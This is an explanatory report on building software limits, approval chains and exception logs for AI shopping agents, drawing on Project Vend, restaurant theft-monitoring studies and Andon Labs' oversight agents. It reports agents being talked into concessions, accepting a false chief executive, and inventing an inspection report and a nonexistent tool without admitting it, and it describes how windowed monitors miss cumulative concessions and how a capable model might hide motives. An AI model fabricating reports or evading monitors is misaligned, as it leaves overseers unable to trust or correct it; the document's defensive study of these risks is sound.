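- The checkout enforces a price floor. When the agent requests a sale, the checkout looks up the lamp's minimum price, say $80, and rejects anything lower.
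- The refund tool applies an authority cap of $20 per order. It adds the new request to anything the shop has already refunded on that order, and refuses if the total would exceed $20. If it checked only each request, five $20 refunds would return the full $100.
- The software keeps a concession budget for each customer and for each day. It checks both totals before a payment and reserves the money, so that two conversations can't spend the last $20 at the same moment.
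- The software sends larger requests to a person, which is called *escalation*. It holds the payment until that person has looked at the order and approved it.

A shop can combine limits and approvals. For example, it might let the agent refund up to $20 on its own, set a daily budget for those refunds and send any larger refund to the owner for approval.

### Keeping the limit out of the model's reach

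Suppose a customer convinces the agent that the shop owes her a $100 refund, when it owes her nothing. The table shows what happens under each limit on its own.

| Limit | What the shop pays |
|---|---|
| An instruction never to refund more than $20 | $100 |
| A price floor of $80 | $100, because the floor covers sales and not refunds |
| A cap of $20 per order | $20 |
| A budget of $20 per customer and $300 per day | $20, or less if either budget is running out |
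| A person's approval for anything over $20 | $20, plus anything more the person approves |

The model has to apply the instruction limiting refunds, so the instruction fails once a customer has persuaded the model to make an exception. A cap built into the refund tool still holds, because the tool only checks the refund amount against the cap and the customer's story isn't part of that check.

A limit outside the model can also fail if the agent can skip it, change it or supply the facts it relies on. In the CRAFT tests, for example, some retail agents changed orders without a valid token because the tools for changing orders didn't require one. To keep an agent from skipping a check in this way, the tool that issues the payment has to run the check itself.

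Anthropic's first agent could change the checkout prices in its shop. If the lamp shop set its floor at 80% of the listed price, an agent with the same power could lower the floor by lowering the listed price, so the floor should be in a table the agent can't edit.

A refund limit that depends on the reason for the refund is also weak if the agent chooses the reason. Suppose the tool allows $100 for a faulty lamp and $20 for any other complaint. A customer then only has to persuade the agent to choose "faulty". The limit is much stronger if the larger refund becomes available only after a worker has received and tested the lamp.

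In September 2026 Anthropic released *Building Commerce Agents with Claude*, a blueprint for retailers that want to build shopping agents. It includes guardrails. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Built the Shopping Brain and Skipped the Wallet* (2026) reports that checkout stays with retailers and their partners. A retailer can therefore enforce price floors in its own software, but it still has to set them.

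An agent with a $20 cap can still promise a customer $100, and the seller may have to honour that promise. The seller can reduce this risk by having the software, not the model, write any message that confirms an amount.

### Sixty small concessions a day

A shop can lose a lot of money even if its agent never exceeds the cap on each transaction. Suppose the lamp shop's agent has 400 conversations a day, and 15% of them end in an unauthorised $20 concession. Those 60 concessions would cost the shop $1,200 a day, or $438,000 a year, although each one is within the $20 cap.

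A limit of $20 per customer cuts the loss to $400 a day if the 60 concessions go to 20 people who each ask three times, but it doesn't help if they go to 60 different people. The limit works only if the software recognises returning customers, and people can avoid it by opening new accounts.

A daily budget of $300 covers 15 concessions, so the shop can't lose more than $109,500 a year. If requests arrive evenly over a 12-hour day that starts at nine, the money runs out at noon.

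The budget blocks valid claims as well as invalid ones. Suppose 12 of the 60 customers are owed $20 because their lamps arrived with a part missing. If these customers are spread evenly through the day, three get paid in the morning and nine get nothing. The budget reduces undeserved payments from $960 to $240, but it also withholds $180 that the shop owes. People who know about the budget can also claim early, which leaves less for everyone else.

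The shop can avoid most of this by using a separate account to pay claims it can verify. If the warehouse's records show that a part was missing, the refund needn't come out of the $300 budget. That budget would cover only goodwill gestures and claims that nobody can check. Once it runs out, the software could send new requests to a person instead of refusing them.

### An AI manager for the office shop

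Anthropic tried an approval chain in the second phase of Project Vend. It put an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, in charge of the shopkeeper, Claudius, partly to stop Claudius from discounting indiscriminately and giving too much away.

Seymour set goals, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the two agents. In one message, Seymour required Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions and banned prices below a 50% margin.

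After Seymour's appointment, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away fell by half. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Some of those customers may have deserved leniency, but Anthropic doesn't report how many.

Refunds also tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that a discount may leave the shop some profit, while refunds and credits give up all the revenue. It concludes that the shop may have started making money despite its manager.

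### When one concession replaces another

Anthropic doesn't report how many concessions of each kind there were before the change, or what they cost. The percentages alone can't show whether the shop gave away more or less in total. An invented shop with the same percentage changes illustrates the problem:

| | Cost of each | Before | After | Total cost before | Total cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
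| Discounts | $5 | 100 | 20 | $500 | $100 |
| Free items | $10 | 20 | 10 | $200 | $100 |
| Refunds | $20 | 10 | 30 | $200 | $600 |
| Store credits | $20 | 10 | 20 | $200 | $400 |
| All concessions | | 140 | 80 | $1,100 | $1,200 |

This shop makes 43% fewer concessions but spends 9% more on them. If it had started with only two refunds and two credits, its total cost would have fallen from $780 to $400. An owner who tracked only discounts would see an 80% improvement in both cases.

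A shift from discounts to refunds and credits is a form of displacement, the usual objection to situational crime prevention. In the office shop, the manager's quoted rules set a minimum margin for prices but no maximum for refunds. A customer who can't get $10 off may be just as happy with a $10 credit, which an agent that tends to accommodate customers can easily grant. Anthropic didn't test this explanation, and some of the extra refunds may have come from business growth, since more orders mean more chances for something to go wrong.

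Car dealers have responded in a similar way to the caps that some American states place on loan interest rates. Melzer and Schroeder (2015), in *Loan Contracting in the Presence of Usury Limits*, found little sign that these caps stopped risky borrowers from getting car loans. Where a cap would have made a loan too cheap, dealers provided the financing themselves and charged more for the car, which kept the monthly payments about the same.

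A seller can make displacement harder by counting every kind of concession towards one budget. If the lamp shop allows $20 per order, a customer who has had $15 off can get only $5 more, whether as a refund, a credit or a free bulb. The shop has to give the software a cash value for everything the agent can grant, including free delivery and extended warranties, because customers will ask for whatever is left out.

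### A supervisor with the same weaknesses

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the lamp shop's agent accepts 20% of false stories, and a supervisor also accepts 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of false stories get past both. If the same stories fool both, 20% still get through, and the supervisor delays decisions without catching any more false stories.

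Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model and missed some of the same problems. An engineer once asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

The manager also didn't always follow its own advice about discipline. Anthropic's staff sometimes found that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Firmer instructions eventually stopped this.

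A supervisor running on a different model might share fewer of the agent's weaknesses, but Anthropic didn't try one in this role. If the supervisor reads only the agent's summary, it sees a customer's false story as the agent's own conclusion. Before it approves a refund for a parcel that a customer says arrived empty, it should see the order, the parcel's recorded weight and the customer's earlier claims.

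An approval chain also needs a secure way to identify the approver. When Anthropic's staff voted on a name for the new manager, one employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". After more suggestions, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was now the shop's actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in. The Journal's forged board papers later worked because of a similar weakness. A shop should record its approvers in software that only the owner can change, and accept approvals only from their accounts.

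### Why checking first helped more

Anthropic ranks required procedures among its most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius tended to quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date when asked for a new product. Anthropic then instructed it to check both with its research tools before replying. Its prices tended to be higher and its delivery estimates longer after that, but both were more realistic.

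The procedure gave Claudius facts it had lacked, while the manager mostly added another opinion. An agent that knows a metal cube cost $60 has a reason to refuse an offer of $50. Other changes worked the same way. The inventory system now always showed what the shop had paid for each item, and a new tool let Claudius collect payment before ordering.

This evidence is more about pricing mistakes than persuasion. The procedure was still only an instruction, and Anthropic reports that employees who tried to trick the agent still found ways to do it. A shop that wants a similar check on refunds can build it into the software, so that it blocks a refund until the agent has opened the order and the return record.

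Even Anthropic's ranking of the changes is a judgement, because so much changed between the two phases. The company replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote the instructions, and added a customer database, a web browser and other tools. It also added a separate AI agent, Clothius, to sell custom merchandise, which left Claudius selling mainly food and drink. The shop opened branches in New York and London, and employees grew tired of asking for discounts.

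Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, but Anthropic kept changing the system throughout and saw no clear boundary between the phases, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. To isolate the manager's effect, Anthropic could have sent a random half of Claudius's requests to Seymour and let Claudius decide the rest, then compared the total cost of all concessions in each half.

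### What strict limits cost

A fixed limit will sometimes block a good decision. If the lamp costs the shop $70 and the price floor is $80, the checkout will reject an offer of $78, and the shop will miss $8 of profit. The limit may still be worth keeping, because if the shop makes one exception, other customers may soon ask for the same.

Wrongly refused claims can cost more. A $20 cap would leave Erik, whose lamp doesn't work, $80 short unless the agent could send the rest of his claim to a person.

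Customers can also come to treat a limit as a target. Suppose the 60 customers who get a concession each day receive $8 on average, under the $20 cap, so the shop loses $480 a day. If word spreads that the agent can give $20, and they all ask for and get that amount, the loss rises to $1,200, although the cap and the number of concessions haven't changed. Homburg and Hahn similarly list more bargaining by customers as one drawback of letting salespeople set prices.

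Keeping the cap out of the agent's instructions prevents the agent from revealing it. But customers can still find the cap by asking for $40, then $30, then $20, and share what they learn. A shop can require evidence for each concession, so that knowing the maximum isn't enough to get it.

### Too many requests for one person

If a person spends five minutes approving or rejecting each of the lamp shop's 60 daily requests, the work takes five hours a day. At $24 an hour that costs $120, so this pays for itself only if it stops at least six undeserved $20 payments a day.

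The work of reviewing requests also grows with the number of conversations. An agent that handles ten times as many customers would produce 600 requests, and one person working eight hours would have 48 seconds for each. A reviewer that rushed may approve nearly everything, which removes the protection, or refuse nearly everything, which hurts honest customers. The shop can keep the queue short by sending only large or unusual requests to the reviewer and relying on the cap and budget for the rest.

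Approval systems for human salespeople have had similar problems. Gangadhar cites a company where more than 80% of cases were "exceptions" that marketing and sales staff had to negotiate with each other. When most cases need an exception, the standard rule is probably wrong, and changing it would save more time than adding approvers.

### California's fifteen minutes

From 1 January 2027, *AB 1609* (GovBuddy, 2026) will require companies in California with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide to let customers ask for a human representative instead of a chatbot during business hours. The company must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or to offer an appointment within one business day.

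Companies must also try to keep each later wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. They may not pass a chatbot off as human. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue under the law. Exemptions include emergencies and many hospital communications.

The Office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026), who wrote the bill, argued that automated systems often struggle with cases that need judgement, flexibility or empathy. A fixed refund limit also handles those cases worst. CalChamber (2026), a business group that led a coalition letter on the bill, warned that strict time limits could push employees to put speed before care. Both concerns apply to a company whose AI agent refuses many refunds, because refused customers will ask to speak to a person, leaving staff less time for each case.

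The law guarantees access to a person but doesn't require that person to have any power over refunds. A company could comply by connecting Erik to an employee who can only repeat that the limit is $20. Escalation can correct the agent's mistakes only if the employee has the order records and the authority to pay Erik the other $80.

Software suppliers are preparing for more of these handoffs. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handoffs into their AI service products. Zendesk has also stopped charging for conversations that a human finishes, so its customers no longer pay the software fee on top of the employee's time for those cases.

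## What can exception logging catch that limits miss?

A log of concessions can reveal many small ones that add up, such as a cashier giving $15 off forty times a month in a shop with a $20 cap. It can also reveal losses the shop never thought to limit. But a log shows losses only after they happen, and an AI agent that gives too much away will keep doing so until somebody uses the log to correct the agent.

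### How shops review their tills

Shops use software to search till records for transactions outside the normal pattern, a practice they call *exception reporting*. ECR Retail Loss' *New thinking on EBR tools*, an invitation to a meeting of retailers, lists typical triggers: unusual refunds, frequent voids (cancelled sales), excessive discounts and unauthorised price changes. A shop might add refunds without a receipt. Exception reporting was one of the top five tools against internal theft in a survey of American retailers, according to Mosqueda, an editor at the trade magazine Security Management.

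Suppose the lamp shop has 20 clerks who each make 500 sales a month. Clerks may take up to $20 off a damaged lamp, and they typically do so on 2% of sales, or ten times a month. One clerk does it forty times, taking $15 off each time. The cap never stops her because every discount is within it. But her monthly count stands out, since chance alone would rarely take a clerk above about twenty.

A high refund count is only a reason to look more closely, because the cashier may work at the counter where customers bring damaged goods. Shops check the flagged transactions against video, and newer systems link each till record to the matching footage, according to ASIS International. *Strategies to Detect and Prevent Workplace Dishonesty* (Hayes, 2008) recommends that managers also phone some of the customers named on refund slips. If one of them has never been in the shop, the refund was probably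 fake.

*Customer Refunds and Incomplete Sales Transactions*, a training scenario for auditors from the US Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General, shows why counting the cash in the till isn't enough. A customer at a shop on a military base goes out to fetch her chequebook. A manager working the till suspends her sale, takes her payment when she returns, and never completes the sale in the system. The till balances at closing time because it recorded no sale.

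The auditor finds that this manager never resumed 80% of the sales he suspended and had 90% more of these unfinished sales than the other cashiers. He could have taken $15,000 in three months. Another manager in the scenario approved $3,000 of refunds to himself over six months. Those refunds followed the shop's rules, which required a manager's approval for every refund, but nobody reviewed what the managers approved.

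Exception reporting still misses most dishonesty. ECR Retail Loss estimates that retailers detect 2% of cases despite decades of investment in these tools, though the figure is rough because undetected cases are hard to count. Hayes thinks coworkers notice dishonesty faster than the software. An AI agent has no coworkers beside it, but the person who packs a $100 lamp that sold for $1 may notice the price, and should have an easy way to report it.

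### Theft software in 392 restaurants

The best evidence on this kind of monitoring comes from American restaurants. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 restaurants in five chains as they adopted a program called Restaurant Guard. The program looked for ways that servers keep customers' cash, such as voiding a sale after the customer has paid. In the most common method, the "wagon wheel", a server moves a drink that one customer has paid for onto the bill of another who ordered the same drink. Both customers pay, but only one drink is recorded as sold, so the server keeps the price of the other.

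Managers got a weekly report naming the servers involved. The software's maker, NCR, also ran the program on records from before each restaurant adopted it. Managers never saw those results, but the researchers could use them to compare theft before and after adoption.

Restaurants started using the software at different times, mainly because of the NCR installation team's schedule, so those still waiting served as a comparison group. Say one restaurant adopts the software in March and another in June. If weekly revenue between February and April rises by $4,000 at the first and $1,000 at the second, the estimated effect is $3,000. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes the effect of whatever influenced both restaurants, such as the season.

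| Weekly result per restaurant | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Detected theft | down about $24, or 22% |
| Total revenue | up $2,975, or about 7% |
| Drink sales | up $927, or about 10.5% |

Customers' tips also rose by about 0.3 percentage points, from an average of 14.8% of the bill.

Detected theft started small, at $108 a week for the average restaurant. NCR had designed the program to flag only blatant cases, because falsely accusing a server is harmful. Detected theft was $7 a week lower in the first month and $48 a week lower in the third, though the researchers couldn't observe every restaurant for that long.

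The rise in revenue was more than a hundred times the fall in detected theft. Part of the rise may have come from a drop in theft that the software never flagged. When a server stops voiding sales that customers have paid for, recorded revenue goes up even though the restaurant serves no extra meals. But Pierce and colleagues mainly attributed the rise to servers selling more drinks and giving better service. Servers earned much of their income from tips, so they had a reason to do this once they could no longer steal.

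They later became less sure. The 2015 journal version of *Cleaning House* considers four explanations. Servers may have put their effort into earning tips instead of stealing, had more attention to spare for customers, felt that the workplace was fairer, or felt that managers were watching everything more closely. A course summary from Temple University, Joe's *Week 11*, reports that the published results cast doubt on the first two and were mixed on fairness. The sense of being watched seemed to fit best, although the researchers couldn't test it directly.

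The restaurants also began ranking their servers' productivity at the same time, which alone could have raised sales. Bartenders weren't in the rankings, yet their sales and tips rose too, so the rankings probably don't explain the whole effect. The study's data couldn't show whether servers switched to stealing food or drink from the stockroom, a form of displacement.

Few managers fired anyone. Replacing servers was expensive, and an accusation could cause resentment, so most managers hinted at the new software or announced it. Nearly all of the improvement came from servers who stayed and changed their behaviour. Servers with detected thefts before adoption became more likely to leave, but they didn't tend to leave just after they appeared in a report, which suggests they resigned rather than being fired.

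*The Influence of Peers in Worker Misconduct*, a later study by Chan, Chen and colleagues, covered 83,153 servers at 1,049 restaurants. It shares two researchers with the earlier study and includes the earlier data, so it isn't an independent test. Servers stole more when they worked alongside people who usually stole a lot. But on days when those colleagues stole more than usual, servers stole less, and this effect was stronger once the restaurant had monitoring software. Chan and colleagues suggest that servers feared a day of heavy theft would draw the manager's attention.

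### Why most flags are wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when improper transactions are rare. The lamp shop's clerks make 10,000 sales a month between them. Suppose 50 of these are improper, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 2% of the proper ones:

| | Improper sales | Proper sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 199 | 239 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,751 | 9,761 |
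| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 239 flags, about one in six, are correct. In general, if *b* is the share of transactions that are improper, *c* the share of those the detector catches, and *f* the share of proper transactions it flags, the share of flags that are correct is *bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Reviewing the flags at five minutes each would take about 20 hours and cost $480 at $24 an hour. If each improper sale lost the shop $20, the 40 true flags would represent $800 in losses. The shop has usually lost that money before anyone reviews the flags, so the review pays off only if it prevents later losses.

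The shop could use a stricter detector that flagged only 0.1% of proper sales and caught half of the improper ones. It would give 25 true flags and 10 false ones, but would miss 25 improper sales instead of 10. NCR made a similar choice with Restaurant Guard. A shop can be less cautious about flagging an AI agent's sales, because a false flag won't hurt the agent's morale, but it must protect honest customers from the suspicion that false flags create.

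A second check helps a great deal if it uses different information, as video does for a human cashier. Suppose the shop compares all 239 flags with the order and return records, and this check also catches 80% of improper sales and wrongly flags 2% of proper ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's, about 32 true flags and 4 false ones remain, so nearly nine in ten are right.

Grouping the flags by clerk also helps. If one clerk made all 50 improper sales, she would have about 49 flags and each of the others about ten. That difference would show where to look, even without proof that any single sale was improper. If the improper sales were spread evenly, each clerk would have about 12 flags and none would stand out.

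### What to record about each concession

An AI agent's software can record much more than a till can. A useful log entry includes at least the six items below. The example is a customer who complains about a scratched lamp.

| Item | Example | Who or what should supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $15 refund on a $100 lamp | Payment software |
| Rule departed from | No refund for damage without a photo | Software that checks the rules |
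| Stated reason | Lamp arrived scratched | Agent |
| Evidence seen | Order record opened, no photo received | Record of the agent's tool calls |
| Customer | Account number | Login system |
| Running total | $45 to this customer in 90 days, $270 to all customers today | Payment software |

The running total matters most for concession creep. A reviewer who sees only a $15 refund has little reason to object, but may reconsider if the log shows it is the customer's third. Each entry should also record which model and instructions the agent was using, so the owner can tell whether a rise in concessions followed a change to either.

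The log also needs to include the agent's promises to customers. The payment software doesn't record these, so another program has to search the conversations for amounts and compare them with what the shop paid.

The shop can use these records to group concessions by the customer's story instead of by cashier. If 30 of this month's 40 true flags involve customers who say they are furnishing their first flat, the agent is probably too easily persuaded by that story, which the shop couldn't learn from a cap.

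### Reasons the agent may make up

The stated reason is the least reliable item in the log. The agent may record a customer's lie as fact, and a blank "reason" field can lead it to write a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its decision.

No source described here measured how often agents invent reasons for concessions. The closest evidence is from Andon Labs, whose agents invented documents, tools and the pricing team described earlier. A staff member asked one agent for the latest monthly safety inspection report on its vending machine, but no such document existed. The agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it had no file, yet it supplied a link, an inspection date and findings that included a repaired cabinet hinge. It also claimed to have emailed a copy.

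Another agent, running on GPT-5, described a tool that put items in an Amazon basket for a person to approve. It had no such tool, but when asked for details, it gave the tool's name, its inputs and what it returned. In nearly all the deception Andon Labs found, an agent similarly made something up to satisfy the person asking. An agent that has to justify a refund to a reviewer might do the same.

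The shop can still check the agent's stated reason. If the agent writes "photo shows a deep scratch" but the record of its tool calls shows that no photo arrived, the mismatch is a better warning than the $15 amount. This only works if the agent can't edit that record. The log should also separate customers' claims, such as "the parcel was empty", from recorded facts, such as "the carrier recorded a weight of 40 grams".

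### Andon Labs' automated reviewers

At Andon Labs' seven vending machines, people could still read almost every exchange with a customer, but not all of the agents' other output, such as reasoning, tool calls and messages to one another. The company therefore set up AI reviewers, which it calls oversight agents, to monitor the vending agents and report obvious misbehaviour or harmful content as it happened.

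Each reviewer sees only a short stretch of messages, called a window, to save money. The windows overlap, so a request and its answer should appear together in at least one of them. But Andon Labs points out that a reviewer with so little context often can't tell whether what an agent writes is true.

A short window can also miss concessions that build up gradually. Suppose each window covers 20 messages, and a customer gets 5% off in message 10, another 5% in message 50 and free delivery in message 90. No reviewer sees two of these concessions together, and each looks harmless alone. Including a running total in every window would be a simple fix for this particular problem.

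Andon Labs also runs a slower review from time to time. It exports the agents' history to text files and gives a reasoning model the largest pieces that fit in its context window, again with plenty of overlap. This review can connect events that are far apart, but by then the shop may already have shipped the goods. The company describes how it built the system but doesn't report how many problems each stage found or missed, so readers can't judge how well it works.

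Andon Labs also tries to learn about the agents' aims. It asks each agent in a daily message to reflect on its goals and actions. Agents can also write notes that they are told nobody else can see, but the company reads them. Agents that run on reasoning models have to summarise their reasoning. The company expects that a more capable model could realise which of its text people read and keep its real motives out of that text.

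### An agent doesn't fear the log

Restaurant Guard seems to have worked largely because servers knew about it. That fits Clark and Hollinger's survey, in which employees who expected to be caught reported less theft. ECR Retail Loss' *how to reduce staff dishonesty through communications* (2025) applies the same idea to the 98% of cases that shops don't detect. It forecasts that a well-aimed message to staff could cut a retailer's shrink by 10%.

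An AI agent has no job to lose, and a warning that somebody reads the log may affect only some models, as warnings about fines did in the toner experiment. An Andon Labs staff member told the GPT-5 agent with the imaginary Amazon tool that the company might replace its model, watch it closely or shut it down. The agent promised to stop using the tool but never admitted that it didn't exist.

The log therefore helps only if a person, or a program someone has set up, acts on it. If it shows that customers keep winning refunds with a story about missing screws, the owner can make the refund tool check the warehouse's packing record. She can also rewrite the agent's instructions or have a developer train the model on similar conversations. She then needs to test the change by replaying the old conversations, and count how many honest customers the new version refuses.

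Exceptions need to be reviewed faster for an AI agent than for cashiers. If the agent gives away $20 sixty times a day, as in the earlier example, the shop has lost $8,400 by the time a weekly report arrives. The restaurants' managers could wait a week partly because each server could handle only so many tables.

Customers, unlike agents, can worry about being caught. A notice that the shop records refund claims and checks them against earlier ones might discourage some false claims, although the monitoring studies described here tested only staff. The revenue gain seen in the restaurants is less likely with AI agents, because they don't earn tips.

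### When every copy drifts together

Exception reporting usually depends on comparing people with their peers. If the lamp shop replaces its 20 clerks with 20 copies of one agent, the comparison becomes much less useful. Every copy has the same weaknesses, so each may have 12 flags a month, and the report will show nothing unusual even if all of them give away too much.

Human staff can also change their behavior together. Chan and colleagues found that heavy thieves influenced new servers during their first three to five months. In their simulations, doubling one worker's theft raised total theft at an average restaurant by 76%, because colleagues influenced one another. The restaurant's total would show this rise, but comparing its workers with one another would partly hide it.

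Comparing an agent with its own recent past has a similar flaw. Suppose the lamp shop raises an alarm when a week's concessions are more than 20% above the average of the previous four weeks. If concessions grow by 5% every week, each week will be only about 13% above that average, and the alarm will never go off. After a year, concessions that started at $100 a week will be more than $1,200 a week.

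The shop needs a fixed baseline. It can compare each week's concessions, adjusted for sales, with those from the first month after launch, and have a person check a random sample against the written policy. It can also run the same test conversations with the agent every week, with its current notes loaded. If the agent grants a discount it refused in an earlier test, its behavior has changed. If its answers are the same but concessions have risen, customers have probably found more persuasive stories or started asking more often.

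A random sample of *all* conversations is a weak way to find what the detector missed. In the earlier example, 10 of the 9,761 unflagged sales were improper, or about one in a thousand. A reviewer who read 300 of them chosen at random would miss all 10 about three times in four.

### What the log holds about customers

People who ask for refunds often explain why, and their explanations can include an illness, a lost job or a death in the family. A log meant for monitoring the agent can therefore accumulate personal information about customers. Keeping the log longer helps the shop spot repeat claims, but it also means a data breach could expose more of that information.

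Companies also find new uses for data they already have. In a case study of Oracle's software for shops and restaurants, Christl found that employers can use till records to rate and rank cashiers by speed, down to each item scanned. A shop could likewise learn from a concession log which customers accept a refusal without arguing, and be tempted to offer them less.

The shop can record most of what it needs without the customer's personal story. A log entry might hold an account number, the amount and a code for "damaged in transit". The shop might keep the full conversation separately, where only reviewers can open it, and delete it after the dispute period. Photos and free text need the same protection, because customers put more in them than the shop asked for.

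A flag shouldn't count against a customer until someone has checked it. In the worked example, five in six flagged sales were proper. If the software automatically lowered those customers' refund limits, Erik, who wrote four times about a lamp that really was broken, could be one of the first affected.
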